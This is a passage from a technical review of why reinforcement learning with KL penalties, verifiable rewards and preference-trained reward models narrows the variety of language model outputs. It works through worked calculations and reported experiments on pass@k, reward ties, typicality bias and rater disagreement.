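The standard penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own outputs. The forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's outputs. A common view is that reverse KL makes a model settle on a few peaks of a distribution, while forward KL makes it cover them all. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that, for this reason, methods that minimise reverse KL are prone to mode collapse. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, also blame reverse KL for the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning.

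The intuition comes from fitting a simple shape to a complicated one. If a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. A distribution that can take any shape can match both peaks exactly, which makes both divergences zero. GX-Chen and colleagues use this to argue that the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the divergence.

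Swapping the direction of the penalty also changes the target itself. The balancing argument now makes $r(y) + \beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ the same for every output. Calling that constant $\Lambda$ gives

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is larger than any reward and takes the value at which the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards again leave the ratio of A to B at two to one. With A scored 0.1 too high, the ratio is about 4.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 34 at $\beta = 0.01$.

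So forward KL doesn't solve the problem, since the ratio still grows without limit as $\beta$ falls, but the growth is much slower. At $\beta = 0.01$, B keeps 2.8% of the outputs under the forward penalty and 0.002% under the reverse one, a larger difference than the argument of GX-Chen and colleagues might suggest. The forward penalty also suppresses bad outputs less. At $\beta = 0.1$, it leaves C with 0.9%, while the reverse penalty leaves 0.0002%.

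GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that maximising reward with a forward KL penalty is not the same as minimising a forward KL divergence to some fixed target. So although forward KL is reputed to cover every peak, training with a forward penalty won't necessarily do so. They add that some algorithms, including GRPO, may have estimated the forward divergence when their designers meant to use the reverse one.

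### When the model cannot reach the target

For rewards of 0 and 1, C's share of the target goes to zero as $\beta$ falls, and the shares of A and B approach two thirds and one third. Dymetman (2026) analyses this limit in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and calls it the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to valid outputs. One could imitate it by sampling from the reference model and discarding every invalid answer.

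Among all policies that never give an invalid answer, the filtered model has the smallest divergence from the reference model. In the example, its divergence is $\log(1/0.9)$, about 0.105, compared with 0.164 for an even split between A and B and 0.511 for always answering A. The penalty therefore favours keeping the reference model's imbalance over an even split.

A policy that could match its target would seldom need a very small $\beta$. If the reference model is right with probability $v$, the target is right with probability

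$$\mu = \frac{v\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-v) + v\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, a reference model that is right 1% of the time gives a target that is right 99.6% of the time. Dymetman suggests choosing $\mu$ first and calculating $\beta$ from it, because the same $\beta$ has different effects on different models. For a target that is right 90% of the time, $\beta$ should be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

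All this assumes that the network can represent the target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley noted in 2022 that it might not, and Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checks, no model that writes one token at a time can match the distribution of its own outputs after they are filtered by the check. To produce valid outputs in the right proportions, a model has to compute at each step how likely each possible next token is to lead to a valid output. Memorising one valid text is much easier, because the model only has to reproduce that text's next token at each step.

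Suppose that a network can achieve only two policies for the example prompt. The first gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07, which is close to the filtered model but wrong 7% of the time. The second gives 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02, so it is wrong only 2% of the time but almost never produces B. At $\beta = 0.2$ the first policy has the higher objective, 0.929 against 0.900. At $\beta = 0.05$ the second does, 0.960 against 0.930. The switch happens at a $\beta$ of about 0.127, below which the second policy's five extra points of accuracy outweigh the penalty for losing B. Dymetman argues that this happens generally, because a small $\beta$ rewards accuracy above all and the most accurate policies a network can achieve tend to be narrow, so training drifts towards ever fewer valid outputs. He presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

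The same pressure can affect which method a model uses to solve a problem. Suppose a model uses algebra half the time and geometry the other half, and is right in 90% of the algebraic attempts and 80% of the geometric ones. At a small $\beta$, the target keeps the right answers from both methods, so about 53% of its answers use algebra and 47% use geometry. To match the target, the model would have to predict which attempts will succeed. If it can only choose the method, and the success rates stay fixed, the best probability for each method is proportional to $e^{\text{success rate}/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.01$, that favours algebra by about 22,000 to 1, even though every right answer earns the same reward.

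Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general result of this form. They define strategies as groups of solutions that training strengthens or weakens together, and consider a penalty on the strategies' probabilities. If the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough compared with $\beta$, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on that strategy. This holds for the KL penalty and for the Jensen–Shannon penalty, a symmetric relative of KL. It does not apply to strategies with exactly the same average reward, because none of them has a lead over the others.

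Dymetman tested the argument on a model small enough to calculate exactly. Its outputs are sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if the first digit equals the last. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid, and the reference model produces a valid one about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so the third digit can't depend directly on the first. The policy can always produce a valid output only if the first digit can be inferred from the middle one, for instance because the middle digit is a copy of the first.

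At $\beta = 0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At $\beta = 0.1$, 000 alone had 97%, and at $\beta = 0.01$ it had 99.6%. The policy's entropy ended at about 0.04, compared with 2.0 for the filtered model. Eight random reference models gave the same general pattern.

The policy's short memory can explain only part of this collapse, the fall from nine valid sequences to three. A policy that copies each digit can produce 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions without being wrong. Mixing the three in the reference model's proportions has a lower penalty than always writing 000, so it has a higher objective at every $\beta$. The fall from three sequences to one must therefore come from the path that gradient ascent took. Dymetman reports a similar failure in a policy with a full memory, which could represent the filtered model exactly. It still collapsed when training started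 from the reference model at a small $\beta$, but starting from a solution found at a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem.

When the policy cannot match the target exactly, the direction of the divergence matters again, and Kruszewski and colleagues' argument is stronger than it is for a fully flexible model. Their target is the filtered model itself. Reverse KL cannot be used with this target, because it is infinite for any policy that gives an invalid output even a tiny probability. The forward divergence from the filtered model to the policy is finite, and it becomes large if the policy gives too little probability to any valid output. In Dymetman's experiment, the policy that minimises the forward divergence stays far closer to the filtered model than the collapsed policy does, but only 39% of its outputs are valid.

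## Experiments in which every right answer earns the same reward

The target distribution keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the reference model. Experiments that give every right answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0 can therefore show whether a model's answers become less varied for reasons other than the target distribution.

### Why the commoner right answer pulls ahead

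Suppose that each output $y$ has its own adjustable number $z_y$, called a logit, and that its probability is $\pi(y) = e^{z_y}/\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}$. Gradient ascent on the expected reward $J$, with no penalty, moves each logit in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big).$$

Suppose a model gives right answers A and B with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong answer C with probability 0.1. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the expected reward is 0.9, and the logits of A, B and C change by +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09 times the step size. A and B both earn 0.1 more than the average, but A's logit rises twice as fast because A is twice as likely. The next step starts with a larger gap between A and B and widens it again.

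Sinha and colleagues derive this for any pair of outcomes and conclude that collapse is unavoidable, with the odds between outcomes growing exponentially. With rewards of 0 and 1, the odds grow more slowly, because the gap between a right answer's reward and the average reward shrinks as wrong answers disappear. When the equations are solved for very small steps, the ratio of A to B rises from 2 to about 4 when C is down to 1%, about 10 at 0.1%, and about 30 at 0.01%. The ratio has no ceiling, but each increase requires removing most of the remaining errors. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how fast the probabilities move but not the path they follow.

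A KL penalty has no effect on the first step, because its gradient is zero while the policy equals the reference model. Once the ratio has moved, the penalty pushes it back, and with exact gradients and enough steps the ratio would return to two to one. If A and B start equally likely, exact gradients keep them equally likely, with or without a penalty.

### What sampling adds

Real training estimates the gradient from a small group of sampled answers. If A and B each have a probability of 45%, a group of eight might contain five As, two Bs and one C. That group raises A's logit more than B's, so A is more likely to outnumber B in the next group too. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which one of two equally fit gene variants takes over a small population by chance. These random fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so halving them takes four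 times as many samples.

Training also cannot reinforce an answer that is missing from the samples, and rare answers usually are. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in fewer than 8% of groups of eight samples. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* reports that, in a small simulation with three right answers, GRPO settled on an arbitrary one even when all three started with the same probability.

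Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a policy choosing among 300 responses. These included two groups of 20 correct responses, each group representing a different way of solving a problem and starting with about 48% of the probability. The groups' probabilities diverged under sampled training, generally more with 8 samples per step than with 32, but stayed equal in the limit of infinitely many samples.

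They then ran 900 trials with a KL penalty of 0.01 or 0.05, in some of which one group started out smaller. In 92.4% of the trials, one of the two solution methods fell below one expected sample per step within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those recovered during the next 200 steps. With eight samples per step, one expected sample corresponds to a probability of 12.5%, so a method below that threshold may still be in use. But in the typical trial its probability kept falling towards zero, even though the penalty's target kept both methods in their starting proportions.

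### A model asked for 1 or 2

GX-Chen and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight language model with three billion parameters. They asked it to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and let it reason before answering. Either number in the required format earned a reward of 1.0, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds.

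Most runs reached an average reward near 1. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, 1 or 2. It was usually 1, which the model had already favoured before training. The researchers also trained with MARA, their method of adding reward to the rarer good answers. Many of those runs learned the format and still gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. Under both the reverse and the forward KL penalty, MARA matched ordinary training on correctness and produced more varied answers.

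The collapse in the ordinary runs goes further than the target distribution predicts. If 80% of the untrained model's valid answers were 1, the target would also be 80% at every $\beta$, not 100%. If the initial preference for 1 were much stronger, say 99%, the target itself would look like collapse. But that can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because with equal rewards the target never favors the answer that was initially less common. Limited network capacity isn't an obvious cause either, because the network could produce both numbers before training. The feedback loop and sampling noise together can explain both outcomes. MARA's success doesn't identify the cause, because MARA changes both the target and the updates.

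Sinha and colleagues found the same pattern in an agent that moves across a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. When trained with GRPO, the agent put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the agent covered all four.

### Paths through a graph

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied a task that takes more decisions than choosing a number but fewer than solving a mathematics problem. They trained a very small, single-layer language model to write a path from one node of a 100-node graph to another. They first trained it on ten random paths for each training pair of nodes, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for any valid path.

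They proved that without a KL penalty, variety keeps falling on average even after the model stops making mistakes. Sampling noise is the only cause. Suppose two next nodes are both valid and equally likely, and one sample with a step size of 1 updates the policy. The sampled node's probability rises to 73% and the other's falls to 27%. Each node is equally likely to be sampled, so its average probability after the update is still 50%, but the policy is less even whichever node is sampled.

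In the experiment, training accuracy reached 100% and stayed there, but the number of different correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model produced only one path for each pair of nodes. Further training then lowered accuracy on pairs the model had not seen. A KL penalty preserved variety but limited training accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased both effects.

The theorem applies to plain policy gradient, which reinforces every right answer, even when all the sampled answers are right. GRPO gets no signal from a group whose answers are all right, so the noise can affect its training only through groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The effect should therefore fade on problems that the model almost always solves.

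### Mathematics and code

On real problems, researchers mostly measure pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained on verifiable rewards with the base models they started from. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. Code generation showed the same trend.

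In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on 2,000 competition problems, and held back 821 others for testing.

| Training steps | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
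| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Most of the gain in test pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Pass@256 fell even on the training problems, where every right answer had earned a reward.

Yue and colleagues checked two simpler explanations. A model that makes many attempts can reach a right number through wrong reasoning, so they read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so less random sampling does not fully explain the loss.

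Increasing the group size from 8 samples to 32 raised pass@128, as the noise explanation predicts. But that run stopped after 220 steps with a lower pass@1, so pass@128 may have been higher because the policy had changed less. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though the penalty is meant to preserve variety.

The crossover is also less regular than the paper's summary suggests. The paper compared six algorithms, with GRPO run for 150 steps, and three of them produced models with a test pass@256 of 69.2% to 69.7%, slightly above the base model's 69.1%. Li and colleagues trained smaller models and found that GRPO slightly raised average pass@8 over six benchmarks, from 44.2% to 45.4% with 0.5 billion parameters and from 59.9% to 60.2% with 1.5 billion. A loss that appears only at large $k$ would not show up in these pass@8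 results.

### What a fall in pass@k says about variety

A fall in pass@k at large $k$ means that on some hard problems, right answers have become much rarer compared with wrong ones. Pass@k does not measure whether the correct answers to a single problem have become less varied.

The two can still have a common cause, because one network handles all the problems. Suppose a model tries geometry in 10% of its attempts, and a certain problem can be solved only with geometry, which works one time in ten. The model solves the problem in 1% of attempts, so its pass@256 is 92%. If training on other problems favours algebra and reduces the use of geometry to 1% of attempts, the success rate falls to 0.1% and pass@256 to 23%. A loss of variety in methods would then appear as a loss of solved problems. Pass@k alone can't confirm this cause, since the model might instead have become worse at carrying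 out the same methods.

### The overtraining account

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve without giving it new ways of reasoning. Their base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model missed. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

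Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the inference from a falling average. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem. Over the last 15 passes, accuracy on two harder benchmarks (average pass@1) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

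Their explanation uses eight samples per problem to estimate the success rate. If one of the eight is right, the estimate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can concentrate the policy on solutions that are already common. Pass@256 has much room to improve only on problems where all eight samples are wrong.

The argument is somewhat too strong for very hard problems. If a model's success rate is 0.5%, about 4% of its groups of eight answers will contain at least one right answer, yet its pass@256 is only 72%. When Chen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty, groups with no right answer account for 97% of the potential gain, and groups with one right answer account for almost all the rest.

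They followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable, so the average fell. Chance affects these counts, because a problem that a model solves on average once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256.

Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test, training only on problems where none of the eight sampled answers was right. Standard GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which lowers its probability and shifts the policy towards other answers. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they tested. Training only on problems with more right answers tended to lower pass@256, and to lower it further as the number of right answers rose.

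The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to unsolved problems and skips those that the model often solves. On MinervaMath, it raised pass@1 from 24.4% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 close to the base model's (81.1% versus 80.9%), while a plain policy gradient method lowered pass@256 to 72.4%. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. The method also gives right answers less weight than wrong ones. That change alone reduced the losses on some benchmarks, so the choice of problems doesn't explain all of the improvement.

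These results are evidence against a general claim that training with verifiable rewards cannot extend what a model can solve. They support Yue and colleagues' finding that the usual recipe loses coverage, at least in 7-billion-parameter models trained on one set of mathematics problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also attributes the limit to the recipe, because it has no successful solution to reinforce on the problems where a model most needs a new one.

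## What preference data and reward models do with many good answers

An automatic check gives every right answer the same score. A reward model learns its scores from comparisons, and many comparison tasks ask people which of two outputs is better without letting them answer "neither". Do two different but equally good stories then get equal scores?

### Forced choices between equals

The Bradley–Terry model can represent a tie, since equal scores predict an even split. If thousands of people compared stories A and B and half chose each, training would give the stories the same score. But a dataset usually contains only one or a few judgements of any given pair. If A wins a single comparison, the loss $-\log\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so fitting that comparison alone would widen the gap without limit.

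Five raters can't split evenly. If each effectively tosses a coin, they split 3–2 in 62.5% of cases, and the best-fitting reward gap is then $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. A 4–1 split, which happens 31% of the time, gives a gap of 1.39. The typical error in the gap is about $2/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons, so adding raters reduces it slowly. With 100 comparisons the error is 0.2, which at $\beta = 0.05$ changes the odds between the two stories in the target distribution by a factor of 55. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 40,000 comparisons of the same pair.

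A reward model does better than this because it doesn't fit each text separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences, in which the network has to predict the preferred text from features of the texts. If no feature predicts which of two equally good stories a rater will prefer, the best prediction for a new pair is a 50% chance for each. Random choices between equally good texts therefore tend to average out over a large dataset, unless the network memorises its training pairs, but the effect of a feature that slightly sways many raters, such as length, does not.

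In practice the averaging is imperfect. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that Bradley–Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps. It uses an extended model with a third outcome. In the standard form of this extension, a parameter $k > 1$ sets how readily people declare a tie:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + k\,e^{r_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(y_1 \succ y_2) - P(y_2 \succ y_1).$$

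With $k = 5$, the value in *Reward Lightning*, two answers with equal scores tie two times out of three. An answer that scores 2 higher than the other wins 60% of the time, ties 38% and loses 3%. A recorded tie now pulls the two scores together, and the paper reports that the score gaps of tied pairs cluster near zero while clear wins keep large gaps. Human-labelled ties are expensive to collect, so *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which found benefits from the same model, had none to train on.

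### Reward collapse

Some datasets contain rankings of several outputs instead of single pairs. A ranking of four outputs implies six comparisons. Suppose scores must lie between 0 and 5 and a network can choose the four scores freely. Minimising the total Bradley–Terry loss over the six comparisons gives scores of 5, 3.4, 1.6 and 0.

That calculation does not use the prompt. If the four outputs are stories of almost equal quality, their scores should be close together. If one is a right answer and the other three are wrong, the scores should be something like 5, 0, 0 and 0. Training on the rankings gives 5, 3.4, 1.6 and 0 in both cases, because a ranking records the order of the outputs but not how much they differ in quality.

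Researchers named this effect reward collapse in 2023. They derived the spread of scores that various loss functions produce as the number of ranked outputs grows, and proposed choosing the loss function according to the prompt. For open-ended prompts, they wanted scores spread evenly over the range, which happens when the loss levels off quickly as the gap between two scores widens. A loss that keeps falling as the gap widens pushes the scores towards the two extremes, which suits questions with right and wrong answers. In their experiments, choosing the loss by prompt substantially reduced the collapse. However, an even spread still gives different scores to equally good stories. Someone also has to decide which prompts are open-ended, because the rankings don't contain that information.

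The result applies to a reward model that fits its rankings completely. A model that stops training earlier, or sees many conflicting rankings of similar texts, can still learn that some kinds of prompt have smaller gaps than others. Even accurate scores would not guarantee varied answers. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty causes "preference collapse", in which later training exaggerates the preferences that the reward model has learned. They propose a different regulariser that matches those preferences.

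### Separate rewards for open and closed questions

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, wrote separate rewards by hand for open-ended and closed questions. For an open-ended question, such as how to make a good first impression, the reward was the answer's length multiplied by its share of distinct three-word sequences and by its relevance to the question. For a closed question, such as how many films a series has, similarity to a reference answer replaced length and relevance. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two types, and the researchers agreed with about 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100.

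They then sampled ten answers to each test question and measured how much their wording overlapped. The model trained with two formulas gave more varied answers to open-ended questions and more consistent answers to closed ones. Models trained with the same formula for every question gave varied answers to both kinds.

The distinction also affected quality. When Kim and Seo used the open-ended formula for every question in one dataset, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a baseline 41.5% of the time, but the model's score on a separate test of language tasks fell from 34.9 to 22.6. With two formulas, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers 37.2% of the time, and the test score stayed at 34.9. Both results were worse (34.8% and 28.4) when they assigned the question types at random, so the gain depended on matching the formula to the question.

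The baseline was a 34-billion-parameter reward model trained on AI feedback. The policy trained with it also gave varied answers to open questions and consistent answers to closed ones. This is evidence against complete reward collapse, at least for this reward model, but variety was measured by overlap in wording, which can't show whether the answers differed in meaning.

### Rubrics that separate excellent answers

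Good answers can tie exactly when the reward comes from a rubric, a checklist of criteria that another model marks as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, so two quite different answers that meet them all both score 1.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats such ties as a defect. The researchers argue that a policy under heavy training produces mostly high-scoring outputs, so errors in scoring those outputs do the most damage. In their calculations, as the policy moved away from the reference model, a reward that ranked only the best 10% of outputs correctly soon performed almost as well as a perfect one. A reward that misranked the best outputs gave acceptable results at first but then failed.

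Their method starts with a rubric and a pool of strong answers from other models. It scores the answers with the rubric, uses GPT-4.1 to identify what distinguishes the top two, and adds that difference to the rubric. For one medical prompt, two excellent answers tied until the method added a criterion for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did. On health questions, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 31.4% after four rounds of refinement, and to 34.4% when the pool came from a more diverse set of models.

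"Diverse" here describes the answers used to shape the rubric. The win rates don't measure whether the trained model's own answers became more varied, and there is reason to expect them to become less varied on some tasks. Missing the need for imaging is a real fault in a medical answer, but two equally good stories may differ only in that one has a twist. If the rubric's weights sum to 20, a new criterion of weight 1 that rewards the twist creates a 0.05 difference in score between two stories that had tied. At $\beta = 0.01$, this changes the odds between them by a factor of about 148.

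Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes that the quality of the reference model's outputs is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so two outputs almost never have exactly the same quality. The theory therefore doesn't cover this case, where the top ninety outputs are equally good and have no correct ranking for the reward to recover.

### Typicality bias

When raters choose between equally good stories, a bias that most of them share favours the same kind of story on every prompt, whereas random tie-breaking would favour different kinds on different prompts. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that raters therefore prefer typical text even when its quality is no higher. A reward model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would reproduce this bias.

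The paper measures typicality by the probability that a pretrained model gives to a text, and models the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is real quality, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the more helpful answer from the difference in average log probability per token. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical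 had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

Substituting this reward into the target distribution of KL-penalised training gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}\, e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}.$$

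Among outputs of equal true quality, the last factor is constant, so the target probabilities are proportional to the reference probabilities raised to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. This is the same as applying a temperature of $1/(1+\alpha/\beta)$ to whole outputs. At $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 6.7 and the temperature is about 0.15. If the reference model gives good answer A twice the probability of good answer B, the target favours A by $2^{6.7}$, or about 104 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 without the bias.

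That case overstates the effect because the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the average is the total divided by 100, so the power should be $1 + 0.57/(100 \times 0.1)$, or 1.057. The target then favours A by only 2.08 to 1.

The bias can still matter, because the probabilities of two real texts usually differ by far more than a factor of two. An odds ratio of 1.42 means that an answer one standard deviation more typical per token has a reward lead of 0.35. At $\beta = 0.1$ that lead multiplies the more typical answer's odds by 33, and at 0.05 by about 1,100. These figures don't depend on answer length. The data therefore support a bias large enough to narrow the target considerably at small $\beta$, but not the very high powers that come from putting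 $\alpha$ directly into the formula.

Part of the $\alpha$ estimated by the regression could be real quality instead of bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and a pretrained model may well give higher probability to clear text. A further check in the paper has the same ambiguity. On four preference datasets, five pretrained models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one between 51.6% and 61.7% of the time. Raters may prefer familiar text, or better answers may tend to be more probable. GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters.

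A cleaner test would pair stories or jokes that independent raters scored as equal in quality, then check whether people still choose the more typical one. Even if they do, preferences may not be the only source of repetition in the data. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

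### Asking for a distribution instead of one answer

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to each prompt, which is one particular joke when the prompt asks for a single joke and a varied list when it asks for a distribution.

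The researchers compared this with direct requests and with a plain request for a list, taking 30 outputs per prompt from each method. The table shows averages over the models they tested. Diversity is the mean embedding distance in per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality.

| Task | Diversity: one answer | Diversity: list | Diversity: list with probabilities | Quality: one answer | Quality: list with probabilities |
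|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 82.8 |

Diversity rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, while quality fell slightly. Diversity rose further when the model reasoned before writing the list. For poems, it reached 25.8 with no loss of quality. People who compared pairs of outputs also found them less alike. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the rating for jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01.

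Asking for a plain list accounts for 59% of the improvement on stories, 66% on poems and 89% on jokes. When a model writes a list, the earlier items are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. This would reduce repetition regardless of the cause.

Stating probabilities made a clearer difference when the researchers asked models to name a US state. They compared the answers with how often each state appears as the answer to that question in a large collection of web text. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.54 with direct requests, 0.44 with a list and 0.14 with stated probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. When the right behaviour was to choose evenly among options, tuned models gave the same option in more than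 94% of calls. On some prompts, the favoured option's lead was above 14 in log odds, so even at a temperature of 2 it would be about 1,100 times as likely as its rival.

These results show that much of the variety survives training and that a different prompt can bring it out, but they are weak evidence about why direct requests produce less of it. A model whose answers had narrowed because of sampling noise or arbitrary reward errors could respond to the new prompt in the same way. The evidence that typicality bias is the cause comes from the regression, not from the new prompt's success.

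### Raters who disagree

So far the good answers have been ones everybody would accept. A separate problem arises when people want different things. Suppose raters compare a short explanation with a long one, and half choose each. They may not mind which they get, or half may want only short explanations and the other half only long ones. The pooled comparisons are the same in both cases, so Bradley–Terry gives the two explanations equal scores.

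If users have no preference between two explanations, either will do and variety is a bonus. If some users prefer one and some prefer the other, a model that picks at random disappoints each user half the time. It would do better to find out which one the user wants.

Skobelev and colleagues cite two results from 2024 on such disagreement. One, by Chakraborty and colleagues, is that a single scalar reward may be unable to represent a population with several distinct sets of preferences. For example, suppose 80% of raters choose A over B 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose B 90% of the time. The gap between the two scores implies one probability of choosing A, so it can't be right for both groups. Raters choose A in 74% of the pooled comparisons, which gives A a score lead of 1.05. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target multiplies A's odds against B by about 35,000, so the smaller group almost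 never sees the answer it prefers.

The limit applies to a score that doesn't depend on who is asking. If the prompt states the user's preference, each group can have its own scores. If a developer knows the groups but not which one the user belongs to, they can maximise the average reward of the worst-off group, as Chakraborty and colleagues do in MaxMin-RLHF. If each group values its favourite at 1 and the other answer at 0, the best policy under this rule gives A and B equally often, and each group averages 0.5. The linearity proof doesn't apply here, because the lower of two averages is not linear in the probabilities. The rule favours fairness rather than variety itself, so if both groups valued a third answer C at 0.7, always giving C would be better than the mix.

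The other result, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, concerns what the pooled score measures. When raters use different criteria, fitting one reward to their choices amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by its total chance of winning against the others. If every pair appears equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit satisfies

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j)$$

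for every output $i$. The right side is the Borda count, and an output with a higher count must have a higher score.

The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers were compared. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. If only those two are compared, A scores higher. Now add C, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below it, so that A also beats C 60% of the time. A's win rates add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and B's add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The fitted reward is now about 0.31 higher for B than for A, although most raters still prefer A.

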